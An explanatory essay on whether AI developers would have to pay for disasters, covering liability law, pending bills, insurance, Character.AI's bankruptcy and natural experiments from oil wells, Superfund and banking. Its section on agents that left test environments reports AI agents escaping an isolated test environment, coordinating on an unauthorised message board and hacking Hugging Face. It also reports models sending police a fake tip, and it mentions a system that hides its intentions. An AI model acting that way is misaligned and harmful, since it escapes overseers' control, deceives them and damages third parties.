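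Outside scrutiny seems to improve safety. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of American nuclear licensing, found that reactors whose operating licences took longer to review went on to have fewer safety incidents, after allowing for many other differences. Longer reviews may not have caused this, but the finding fits Hausman's view that private owners behave well when someone can close them down. Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that regulators find it harder to be tough on another part of the government. A state is therefore probably more careful when it supervises private AI companies than when it builds the system itself.

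If the government does build the system, it would need critics it couldn't ignore. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) takes no side on whether there should be a single project, but proposes several safeguards for one. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project from training a new model. The project would also have to pause at set levels of risk, and could continue only after making a positive case that the next stage was safe.

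Engineers could also raise concerns through a protected channel that had to resolve them, with a representative to keep their names secret. The Chernobyl engineers had no such channel. Warnings would also go quickly to those in charge, through a system modeled on one the American government set up for urgent intelligence in 1959. In its first year, that system cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

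None of this would make a government wait if it thought a rival was about to win. States have limited dangerous activities before, but usually when their own citizens could see the harm and governments could check on each other. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Parents had been reading about radioactive strontium in their children's milk, and each side could detect the other's atmospheric tests from thousands of miles away. All three kept testing underground, where explosions were harder to detect and most of the fallout was contained. France and China didn't sign, and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward.

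A training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, because from outside it looks like any other work in a data centre. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that a national project develop ways to verify an international agreement, possibly by building the checks into AI chips.

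## Whether AI companies would have to pay, and whether they could

The argument about limited liability assumes a company that causes a disaster will owe damages for it. If no court would order the company to pay, a cap on what it can pay makes no difference. As of December 2026, American law was still largely unsettled on whether AI companies would owe such damages.

Doubt about the law weakens a company's incentive to take care, much as a cap on liability does. Suppose a company could pay for all $1,000 billion of harm its system might do, but victims could prove their case only 30% of the time, however careful the company had been. It would expect to pay $300 billion on average after a disaster, so it would spend $0.9 billion on care instead of $6.9 billion. A company that could pay only $500 billion would expect to pay $150 billion on average and would spend nothing on care.

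### What a victim has to prove

Suppose a delivery company's AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers, the emergency room shuts down, and a patient dies. Her family could sue the developer of the agent's model for negligence. They would have to show that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, that its carelessness caused her death, and that the law compensates their loss.

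According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the family would need to show fault in the developer's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still emerging. This makes carelessness hard to show. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards better testing, much as it has in computer security.

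Causation is harder to prove. The agent's behaviour depended on how the developer trained it, how the delivery company instructed it and connected it to other software, and how well the hospital protected its computers. The family must show that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken proper care. Suppose the developer skipped a test that had a 40% chance of catching the fault. The family loses, because the test would probably have changed nothing. If a hundred families sued over similar accidents, all of them could lose, although the test would have prevented about 40 of the deaths.

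The developer could also blame someone else. If a terrorist used its model to design a virus, the developer would argue that the terrorist caused the deaths, and the victims would have to persuade the court that the developer should have foreseen the crime. And American courts often refuse to award damages for negligence when the loss is purely financial, so if an AI agent caused a blackout, a shop that lost a week's sales might get nothing.

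Product liability avoids some of this, because the family would not have to prove that the developer was careless, only that its product was defective and that the defect caused the death. But when the complaint is about a product's design, many states require the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have prevented the harm. An engineer can point to a stronger fuel tank for a car, but an expert on an AI model would have to show that training it differently would have stopped this particular break-in, and the evidence is inside the company. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for stricter AI laws, calls this an impossible burden. It also complains that developers use contracts to push responsibility onto smaller companies that can't test or fix the model.

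Anat Lior, who teaches law at Drexel University, is more hopeful. She told Axios that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may reasonably infer, without examining the software, that something was wrong with the car. The same inference should work for an agent that does something no properly working agent would do, but it would work less well for a model that gave dangerous advice to someone who asked for it.

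Strict liability would remove the need to prove carelessness or a defect, but Calo thinks courts are unlikely to impose it on AI makers, at least if they see AI as socially useful. This is because many American courts decide whether an activity is abnormally dangerous by considering how great the risk is, whether care can remove it, how common the activity is, and how valuable it is to the community. Blasting with dynamite is dangerous and uncommon, whereas hundreds of millions of people use chatbots. A court might see the training of a self-improving system differently, but no court has yet had to decide.

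### Agents that left their test environments

The question became urgent on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment it had believed was isolated and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated on an unauthorised message board, exchanging over 70,000 messages and files, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). About 700 of the agents carried out the attack.

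Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, counts three companies besides Hugging Face as victims, and Anthropic made similar disclosures about its own models. At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley listed recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government. In October, Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent the police a fake tip during testing.

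OpenAI could clearly pay Hugging Face for the damage, but it is unclear whether the law would make it. The main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that current law might hold nobody responsible.

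Paul Ohm of Georgetown University was a little more optimistic at the Senate hearing, saying that state accident law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could both support civil cases against AI companies, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He also urged Congress to make AI developers strictly liable. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents about the attack, so they may be considering cases of their own.

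### What the White House and Congress want

The Trump administration is relying on existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best way to guarantee safety is for AI's creators to be "liable for what they build and generate." David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, agrees that existing liability law would work better than new rules. *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that on 9 October the administration's new Super Intelligence Force ordered AI companies to report incidents immediately and repair any harm, but did not specify a penalty. Trump called the September accord with AI companies "morally binding," but a moral commitment gives victims no grounds to sue.

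This policy makes sense only if liability is fairly certain and companies can pay. Legal experts told Eastland that hacking law and product liability law may both be too weak, and that there are few precedents for dividing blame between a model's developer and its user.

Members of Congress have proposed several ways to fill the gap. The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy, would amend the hacking statute. Developers would face what is essentially a negligence rule. They would be liable if they knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place, according to a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Operators would be liable if they knew that their agents would recklessly cause damage. The bill includes both criminal and civil penalties.

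Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act goes further. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers and would hold developers responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Of the two proposals, only Trahan's would give a company a financial reason to consider whether to build a dangerous system at all, but it would do nothing about damages that the company couldn't pay.

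The AI LEAD Act would put AI systems under federal product liability law. Individuals, groups of victims and state attorneys general could sue under it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. The bill's text on congress.wiki would let a court infer a defect from the circumstances of an accident, much as Lior suggests. Under the bill, victims also would not have to propose an alternative design if the existing one was manifestly unreasonable.

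These are all still proposals, and each would need votes from Republicans who worry more about China. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst said that the United States must keep developing its capabilities and not fall behind.

### Bills that would protect developers

Some legislators have tried to reduce developers' liability instead. An Illinois bill, SB 3444, would protect AI developers from lawsuits over "critical harms" if they had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. Critical harms are those that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion of property damage. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Wired report that OpenAI supported the bill.

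Under SB 3444, a developer that carelessly did $900 million of damage could owe all of it, while one that carelessly did $2 billion might owe nothing. For the largest disasters, the bill would remove the limited deterrence that ordinary liability provides, except against recklessness. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. A rival Illinois bill, SB 3261, would make developers liable when their models seriously harm children.

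Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming has proposed a narrower federal liability shield for AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers. It would require developers to be open about their systems and would not protect reckless developers, according to NBC News. A doctor who relied on a faulty AI diagnosis would be responsible for it. The bill has little to do with catastrophe because it covers advice that a professional can check.

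### Europe's new rules

The European Union's new product liability directive will make court cases easier for victims. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims don't have to prove carelessness. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and if technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the harm. The old rules let countries cap a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries at €70 million or more, and the directive removes that option.

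But only people can claim under the directive, not companies, so Hugging Face couldn't have used it. It also covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data. A company that is sued can defend itself by showing that scientific knowledge at the time was not enough for anyone to discover the defect, although countries can remove that defence for some products. An AI developer would probably try this argument after a disaster that surprised everyone.

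The European Commission also plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over the agent attacks, perhaps as early as December 2026. Under the AI Act, Europe's main AI law, it could fine each company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. Some argue that the Act's research exemption includes testing a model before release, which is when these agents escaped.

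The limit on a fine of this kind depends on the company's size, not on the harm. A company with $50 billion in sales would owe at most $1.5 billion, whether its agents had broken into four companies or shut down a continent's hospitals. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe, which could cost a large developer much more.

### Trout's $20 billion test

A victim who wins in court can collect only what the defendant is able to pay. In 2025, Trout asked which AI companies could survive a $20 billion judgment. The figure comes from the insurance market, where the largest liability and property policies for airlines and nuclear operators pay a few billion dollars each, and Trout doubts that any company's policies add up to more than $20 billion.

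Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay, since each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere could go bankrupt. Anthropic had about $2 billion in annualised revenue and a valuation of about $60 billion, and Trout thought it might survive by raising more money if its investors weren't frightened. OpenAI was in a similar position. It was valued at $300 billion but had reportedly lost $5 billion in 2024 and seemed likely to lose more. Trout thought xAI would cope better than most start-ups because Elon Musk, then worth about $374 billion, backed it.

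Musk's fortune may not help, however, because victims of xAI would get his money only if he chose to provide it. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, but a parent company is a shareholder too. If SpaceX kept the AI business in a separate subsidiary, victims could claim only the subsidiary's assets unless a court pierced the corporate veil.

The leading companies have since become much richer. The annual reports of Alphabet and Meta give these approximate figures for 2025:

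| | Alphabet | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Net assets at the end of the year | $415 billion | $217 billion |
| Cash and securities | $127 billion | $82 billion |
| Long-term debt | $47 billion | $59 billion |
| Profit for the year | $132 billion | $60 billion |

Alphabet could pay a $20 billion judgment from about eight weeks' profit, and Meta from about four months'. OpenAI probably could pay too, since it announced in March 2026 that investors had committed $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, although it may not have received all of that money. A judgment of that size would take about a quarter of the $81.3 billion Anthropic raised by going public. None of the leading companies is now clearly judgment-proof at $20 billion, though many smaller ones still are.

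But insurers might cover at most $20 billion, and an AI disaster could do far more damage. If a company had to pay for $1 trillion of damage, Alphabet might survive, because its shares were worth about $4 trillion in early 2026 and most of its profit comes from advertising, which people would still buy after an AI accident. Meta's survival would be more doubtful. OpenAI and Anthropic would almost certainly go bankrupt, since nearly everything they are worth depends on AI. So limited liability probably distorts the decisions of specialised AI companies more than those of Alphabet, even when investors value them similarly.

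### What would be left after a disaster

A company's valuation mostly reflects profits it hasn't earned yet. Trout notes that AI start-ups own mainly algorithms, brands and know-how, which are hard to sell when a company fails. Their most valuable employees can leave, and California law doesn't let companies enforce non-compete agreements against them. In 2023, within days of the OpenAI board's attempt to remove Sam Altman, more than 700 employees threatened to quit and join Microsoft.

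Suppose a specialised AI company is worth $1,000 billion. It has $80 billion in cash, and chips and buildings that cost $70 billion. It owes $50 billion to lenders who have a claim on those chips and buildings. One of its systems then causes $1,000 billion of harm. Regulators suspend its models, its customers leave, and the chips and buildings sell for $35 billion, half what they cost. All of that goes to the lenders, who are still owed $15 billion.

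The company has also promised to rent computing power for years, and the data centres' owners claim $105 billion for the broken contracts. They and the lenders share the $80 billion in cash with the victims, so each gets about seven cents on the dollar, or about $71 billion for the victims. Such contracts can be very large. In November 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had commitments of about $1,400 billion over eight years.

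The owners in this example lost $1,000 billion, as much as the harm they caused. In that sense they were not judgment-proof, and they had good reason to be careful. But the damages took only the company's cash, and the owners lost most of the money because customers and regulators abandoned the company. They would have lost that part even if nobody could sue. If a disaster would destroy a company's business anyway, liability adds little to its incentive to be careful, though it still matters to the victims.

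Liability adds much more when the business would survive. Suppose a company's AI helped cause a pandemic but nobody could prove it for five years. Customers might keep paying, and only a court could make the owners bear the loss. A bankruptcy court can then keep the company running and give its shares to the victims, so that they share in its future profits. If the company were still worth $400 billion, the victims could receive most of that.

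A company facing a smaller judgment can raise money from investors, as Trout suggests OpenAI or Anthropic might do. This works until the company owes more than its business is worth. If a company worth $400 billion owes its victims $20 billion, new investors would still own a share of a business worth $380 billion after the debt. If it owes $1 trillion, a new investor's $50 billion would go mostly to the victims, so no sensible investor would provide it. Trout therefore expects start-ups to be either very judgment-proof or not at all, with an unpredictable threshold between the two.

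### Who controls Anthropic

Shareholders bear the cost of damages, so damages affect decisions only if the people in charge care about the share price. Anthropic's filing to go public in October 2026 gives outside shareholders almost no control, as Fortune reported that month. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees cannot directly hold the company's shares, elects a majority of the board. On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote.

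Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, and can do so without losing that vote. A founder with $20 billion of shares who kept the pledge would have the same power but only $4 billion left to lose. She would also have less to gain from a reckless gamble, and trustees without shares would have no direct financial reason to want one. The usual argument that owners gamble because they keep the winnings therefore fits Anthropic's structure less well than it fits most companies. But the threat of damages also gives the founders and trustees less reason to be careful, so their caution depends largely on what else they care about.

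The structure could also change. The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, and the trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

### What insurers will cover

Insurance could pay victims even after a company ran out of money. Insurance brokers cited by Trout say ordinary business policies probably cover most of the small accidents AI has caused so far, such as chatbots inventing company rules. But few policies mention AI, so insurers could dispute the claims, and some have begun to exclude AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, has introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

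Catastrophes are almost entirely uninsured. Trout says that existing policies nearly always exclude warlike acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. Those exclusions would rule out coverage for many of the ways AI might cause a disaster, including an attack on the power grid. Policies also cap the payout for any single mistake, so one faulty model that harmed 100,000 people might count as one claim.

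Josephine Wolff of Tufts University writes in Tufts Now that insurers have little data on AI accidents to help them set prices, and fear that the losses could be enormous. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI couldn't buy as much cover as it might need, and put its cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, which is 1.5% of Trout's $20 billion. Some AI companies have considered insuring themselves by setting aside investors' money. This could help pay for lawsuits, but it wouldn't add to the money the company already had to compensate victims.

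Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, worries mainly that businesses will put off using AI if they can't insure it. Insurers' retreat could reduce catastrophic risk if it made companies do less of what nobody would insure. But no law requires AI developers to have insurance, so they can carry on without it.

### What happened at Character.AI

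Lawsuits against Character.AI have already tested how much a company's high valuation helps victims get compensation. Two former Google engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, founded the company in 2021 to let people talk to AI characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida, Sewell Setzer, killed himself after months of conversations with one of its chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October, and other families later sued too.

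In 2025 a federal judge let most of Garcia's case go ahead. According to UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product*, the judge ruled that the chatbot app could count as a product, and that Garcia's claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, without disclosing the terms.

Character.AI's owners had already received far more than its victims are likely to get. In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the company's technology and hire back its founders. Much of that money reportedly bought out the shareholders. A bankruptcy court can sometimes order shareholders to return payments that left a company unable to pay its debts, but the claimants would have to prove that these payments did so.

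Futurism reported that Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In early December, the company said that a buyer had won its platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to court approval. That is about 3% of the company's 2023 valuation. The company said that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Forty-two state attorneys general had objected to a sale of users' chats.

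Buyers in these auctions usually take the business free of its old debts, so people with claims against Character.AI would have to collect from the $32 million and whatever else the company has left. Bankruptcy pauses most lawsuits against a company, and its secured lenders and bankruptcy lawyers are paid before victims. If they took $12 million and the remaining creditors claimed $200 million, those creditors would get ten cents on the dollar from the sale.

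One large verdict could exceed that. In 2025 a Florida jury awarded more than $240 million over a single fatal crash involving Tesla's self-driving software, over seven times what the auction raised. Character.AI's claimants could still recover more if the company has insurance that covers their cases, or if they can hold Google responsible. Google can afford to pay all of them. A family without a claim against Google may recover only a few cents on the dollar for a child's death from Character.AI, which investors once valued at $1 billion.

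## What happened elsewhere when owners and insurers had to pay

AI developers don't have to carry insurance, and no court has made their shareholders pay for a disaster, so nobody can yet observe how such rules would change what developers do. Other industries have long had rules like these. When a legislature or a court changes how much some owners can lose but not how much similar owners can lose, economists can compare the two groups. They call this a natural experiment because it works much like a trial with a control group, although nobody designed it.

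### Small oil companies in Texas

More than 8,000 companies produced oil or gas in Texas in the six years before March 2002, and three in five earned less than about $250,000 a year from it. An old well needs a cement plug to keep oil, gas and salty water out of the groundwater. NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* puts the usual cost at $20,000 to $180,000 per well. A company with ten old wells could owe more for plugging them than it earned in a year. Many such companies went bankrupt and left their wells to the state, which calls them orphan wells.

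In June 2001 Texas passed a law requiring every oil and gas company to post a bond or similar security. Lawyers call this a financial responsibility requirement, because a firm must show it can pay before doing something hazardous. The company pays a bond seller a yearly fee. If the company abandons its wells, the seller pays the state up to a fixed amount and then tries to get the money back from the company. Since the seller may lose money when a company fails, it charges risky companies more or requires collateral.

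Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, measured the rule's effects. Each company had to comply when it renewed its yearly licence, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state regulator assigned the renewal months, so companies couldn't choose when the rule would apply to them, and Boomhower could compare companies already under it with similar ones that weren't yet.

Many of the smallest companies left the industry. The table shows the share of companies of each size that left in the year before the rule took effect and in its first year.

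| Size of company | Year before | First year of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% |

Their wells mostly kept producing under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of companies, 15.6% of leases changed hands that year, compared with about 9% in the years on either side. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), the companies with the worst environmental records left, and production moved to larger companies that followed the rules more closely. Small companies also produced about 5% less after they got their bonds.

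Pollution fell too. Companies leaving the industry abandoned about three wells a month after the rule, down from about 16. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25% overall and by a third among the smaller companies, but hardly changed among the largest drillers. Boomhower also found 69% fewer blowouts (uncontrolled eruptions of oil or gas) per active drilling rig, or 51% fewer when using Louisiana as a comparison.

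The blowout result is the weakest of these. Boomhower couldn't match blowouts to individual companies, so it rests on statewide totals, and it counts from June 2001, nine months before anyone had to comply. In August 2001, Insurance Journal's *Well-Control Coverage Drying Up for Small, Independents in Oil Patch* (2001) also described a growing shortage of blowout insurance for small drillers, which could have pushed risky drillers out of business even without the new law. The departures are much better evidence, because they jumped when the rule took effect and Louisiana had no similar jump.

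Companies still abandoned wells under the law, mostly because the bonds were small. A company with 99 wells could post a single bond of $50,000, or about $505 a well. By 2026 Texas was paying an average of $55,629 to plug each orphan well, according to IEEFA, an energy research institute. The Pulitzer Center (2021) reported that the bonds covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs in 2015, and The Texas Tribune (2025) counted nearly 8,900 orphan wells. Bonds far smaller than the possible harm changed who was in the business and how they behaved, but left taxpayers with most of the clean-up costs.

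### Leaving the danger with a weaker company

The Texas drillers couldn't pay for the harm they caused because they were small. A large company can get the same protection by putting its dangerous work in a small subsidiary or by hiring a small company to do it.

In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins studied whether people formed small companies to avoid liability. They looked at 1967 to 1980, when it became easier for American workers to sue over diseases that appear decades after exposure to a chemical. Small companies multiplied faster in industries with more of these hazards. Ringleb and Wiggins estimated that the wish to avoid liability had raised the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20%. But they couldn't observe why people had founded the companies, and small firms might also have multiplied in dangerous industries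 because safety inspectors visited them less often.

A 1998 Supreme Court decision provides a cleaner test. The Superfund law of 1980 makes the owners and operators of a toxic site pay to clean it up, at an average cost of about $43 million for the worst sites. Before the decision, federal appeals courts disagreed about when a parent company had to pay for an insolvent subsidiary. In seven judicial regions, a parent could be liable if it controlled the subsidiary, and in some of these, even if it only had the power to. In the others, victims had to pierce the corporate veil by showing that the parent had abused the corporate form. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the Supreme Court rejected the broader standards. After that, a parent that kept to normal oversight was not liable unless victims could pierce the veil.

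Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021) compared plants in the seven regions, where parents had gained protection, with plants elsewhere. It also compared plants that belonged to the same parent or used the same chemicals. In the five years after the ruling, the plants whose parents had gained protection put 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground than the others did.

Akey and Appel found that the plants did this with no significant change in output or jobs, but made 15% to 17% fewer changes to their equipment and processes to reduce pollution. In Shavell's terms, care fell and activity stayed about the same. The effect was concentrated in subsidiaries closer to insolvency, as his model predicts. It was also stronger where executives' pay rose with the volatility of the company's shares, which fits the argument that owners like gambles with a wide range of outcomes. Investors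 seem to have understood that the case could benefit parent companies, because shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Court heard it.

One weakness is that companies report their own emissions, although an official audit found the reports within 3% of its own estimates in most industries. Another is that about 85% of the entries show no ground pollution, so the result depends on a minority of plants. The Environmental Protection Agency may also have become less willing to pursue nearly insolvent plants once it could no longer collect from their parents. In that case, weaker enforcement would explain some of the extra pollution, though the ruling would still have caused it.

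Among chemical companies, each extra layer of subsidiaries was associated with 39% more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries*. This is only a correlation, and companies in heavily polluting businesses may have other reasons for a complicated structure.

An owner can also sell the liability to someone who will never pay it. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, followed American oil and gas wells as they changed hands. Wells that earned little were especially likely to go to companies that also earned little. After a sale, the wells produced about as much as before, but their owners were less likely to plug them. A buyer with few assets can pay more for an old well than a rich company because it doesn't expect to pay for plugging it.

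### Bankers who could lose more than their shares

For about 70 years, most American bank shareholders had extended liability. If a bank failed, someone who held a share with a face value of $100 could lose the share and owe up to $100 more towards the bank's debts. Congress imposed this double liability on national banks, and most states did the same for the banks they chartered. By the early 20th century, ten states had kept ordinary limited liability, Colorado had triple liability and California had no limit, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Reducing Banks' Incentives for Risk-Taking Via Extended Shareholder Liability*.

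*Double Liability and Bank Risk Taking* (Grossman, 2001) compares states with different liability rules between 1892 and 1930. Banks with double liability took less risk, and in normal years fewer of them failed. But during banking crises, states with ordinary limited liability had fewer failures. Crises are when extra caution would matter most, so this result weakens the case for using double liability to prevent catastrophes. The comparison is rough, because state totals combine very different banks, and states that chose double liability may have differed from their neighbours in other ways.

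*Shareholder Liability and Bank Failure* (Aldunate, Jenter and colleagues, 2021) compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks during the Great Depression, matching banks of similar size in neighbouring states under the same regional Federal Reserve bank. It used national banks, which had double liability everywhere, to help separate the effect of the liability rule from that of the local economy. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into serious trouble 29% more often than those with extra shareholder liability.

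It is less clear why. In 1928 these banks had no more debt and no less cash than the others, so those figures don't show any extra risk. Their managers may have made worse loans, or taken bigger gambles to recover once the losses began. But depositors may also have run from these banks sooner because they knew that the shareholders wouldn't have to add any money. In that case, some banks failed because of depositors' fears rather than the bankers' decisions. Chemical plants and AI companies have no depositors to start a run, so only part of the 29% would be relevant to them.

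*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) studies bankers in 19th-century New England. A husband there traditionally gained control of the property his wife brought to the marriage, and his creditors could take it. States then passed laws that protected a wife's property, so a banker who married after such a law had less to lose if his bank failed than one who married before it, even if they ran similar banks in the same town.

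Banks whose managers had married after the law borrowed more, were slower to admit losses and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the long depression of 1873 to 1878. The differences were largest where the law had reduced a banker's liability most. Among 142 newly appointed bank presidents, those with protection had not clearly joined banks that were already larger or more indebted, which is some evidence against the possibility that the recently married bankers were younger or bolder men who had gone to riskier banks. Of the banking studies, this is probably the most relevant to companies still run by their founders, because it measures what the decision-makers could lose.

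Legislators quickly abandoned double liability after 1933. During the Depression, thousands of shareholders who had no part in running the banks had received bills under the rule just after losing much of their money, which caused a great deal of resentment. Deposit insurance also seemed to make the rule unnecessary.

### Leaking fuel tanks

Insurance can make owners more careful, but it can also make them less careful because someone else will pay for the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. Trout points out that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh moral hazard. Insurers can reduce losses by charging risky customers more, inspecting them, making them pay part of each loss, or refusing to cover them.

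Petrol stations store fuel in underground tanks, which can rust and leak into drinking water. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011), Haitao Yin, Alexander Pfaff and Howard Kunreuther argue that fines don't work well here because a small station owner can go bankrupt, and that safety rules don't work well because regulators can't inspect every station. An insurer can avoid both problems by charging a premium in advance, based on how likely the tank is to leak.

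American law requires tank owners to show that they can pay for a leak. Many states set up public funds to help them, which charged about the same for a rusty tank as for a new one. In the mid-1990s Michigan closed its fund to new leaks, so owners had to find private insurance, which cost more for old, leak-prone tanks. Yin, Kunreuther and Matthew White found that the switch reduced leaks by more than 20%, or over 3,000 leaks in eight years, because owners closed or replaced bad tanks early.

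The main doubt is whether owners reported all their leaks. Regulators often learn of a leak from the owner, and an owner whose insurance might not pay has a reason to keep quiet. Still, replacing an old tank is a real precaution, and the insurers encouraged it through their listed prices alone.

### Why insurers did little about hacking

Insurance against hacking has a much worse record. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff conclude that cyber insurers have done little to improve their customers' security. They warn against expecting insurers to do better with AI.

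One reason is that insurers couldn't tell which customers were safe. A tank's age and material are good predictors of whether it will leak, and rust works the same way every year. Hackers change their methods when a defence starts to work, so last year's claims are a poor guide to next year's. Sasha Romanosky of the RAND Corporation and his colleagues studied more than 200 cyber policies that insurers had filed with state regulators. Some insurers set prices mainly by a customer's size and industry, without considering its security. A customer of one of these insurers would have saved nothing on its premium by paying for better security.

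Insurers also learned less than they should have from the breaches they covered. Schwarcz and Wolff, in earlier work with Daniel Woods, described how lawyers often direct the investigation after a breach and may tell investigators not to write a full report, to keep damaging findings out of court. The insurer then pays the claim without finding out which precaution would have prevented the breach.

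Competition made things worse, because an insurer that demands expensive security may lose customers to one that only asks them to fill in a form. Trout lists this among the general ways insurance fails. Insurers sometimes underprice risk to win business, and some have encouraged customers to treat safety as box-ticking.

The largest losses also threatened the insurers themselves. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a program called NotPetya in Ukraine, and it spread to companies around the world. The drug maker Merck claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war, and the two sides settled after years in court. Lloyd's of London, the insurance market, later told its members to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. The exclusion gave customers no new reason to prevent a catastrophe.

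Insurers became stricter after they started losing a lot of money to ransomware attacks, in which hackers lock up a company's files and demand payment. The broker Marsh reported that cyber insurance prices in the United States more than doubled during 2021. Many insurers also began to refuse customers who didn't use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity as well as a password. So insurers can push for a precaution when it is cheap, easy to check and known to work, but in this case they did so only after paying thousands of claims.

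### What would be similar for AI companies

An AI company could use a subsidiary as the chemical companies did. Suppose a parent worth $4,000 billion puts its riskiest research in a subsidiary with $200 billion of assets. In the example of a $1,000 billion disaster, the parent would spend $6.9 billion on care if it could lose the full amount, but the subsidiary, considered by itself, would spend nothing.

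The Superfund evidence suggests that real companies respond less sharply than this. Pollution rose by 5% to 9% after the *Bestfoods* ruling, and plants did not abandon precautions altogether. But regulators still inspected those plants, and other laws controlled their waste disposal. An AI subsidiary would face much less supervision, so its response could be larger.

Just as owners have sold old oil wells to poor companies, a large developer could also license a risky model to a start-up with few assets and let the start-up deal with the public. Google's 2024 deal with Character.AI had a similar result, whatever its purpose. Google got the technology and the founders, while Character.AI kept running the service. Users' families sued both companies, so the separation didn't protect Google completely.

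A bond or insurance requirement would probably drive out weak AI companies, as it did in Texas, and having fewer competitors could slow the race. But the companies that left in Texas had the worst records, and the rule worked partly because their wells passed to safer owners. The agents that broke into Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, one of the richest developers. A requirement that removed small start-ups but left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google unaffected would miss the developers that may be causing most of the harm.

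### What would be different

Insurers of fuel tanks have a lot of experience with leaks, since American regulators have confirmed more than half a million of them. There has never been an AI catastrophe, so an insurer would have to guess what to charge for covering one. Insurers do cover nuclear plants despite having had few accidents to learn from, but under a special system created by law. AI also changes faster than reactors do, so an insurer that assessed the danger of one model would have to start again a few months later, as cyber insurers do when hackers change their methods.

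Because disasters are rare, researchers also can't tell from the number of disasters whether a rule is working. Suppose a new insurance requirement cut the rate of AI disasters by 25%, the same as the fall in water violations in Texas. Researchers comparing the totals before and after the rule would need about 110 disasters before it and 80 after it to be reasonably confident that the fall wasn't luck. They would have to rely on smaller incidents, as in the other industries. But a company can reduce its small incidents without reducing the risk of a catastrophe, as in Weil's example of a system that hides its intentions.

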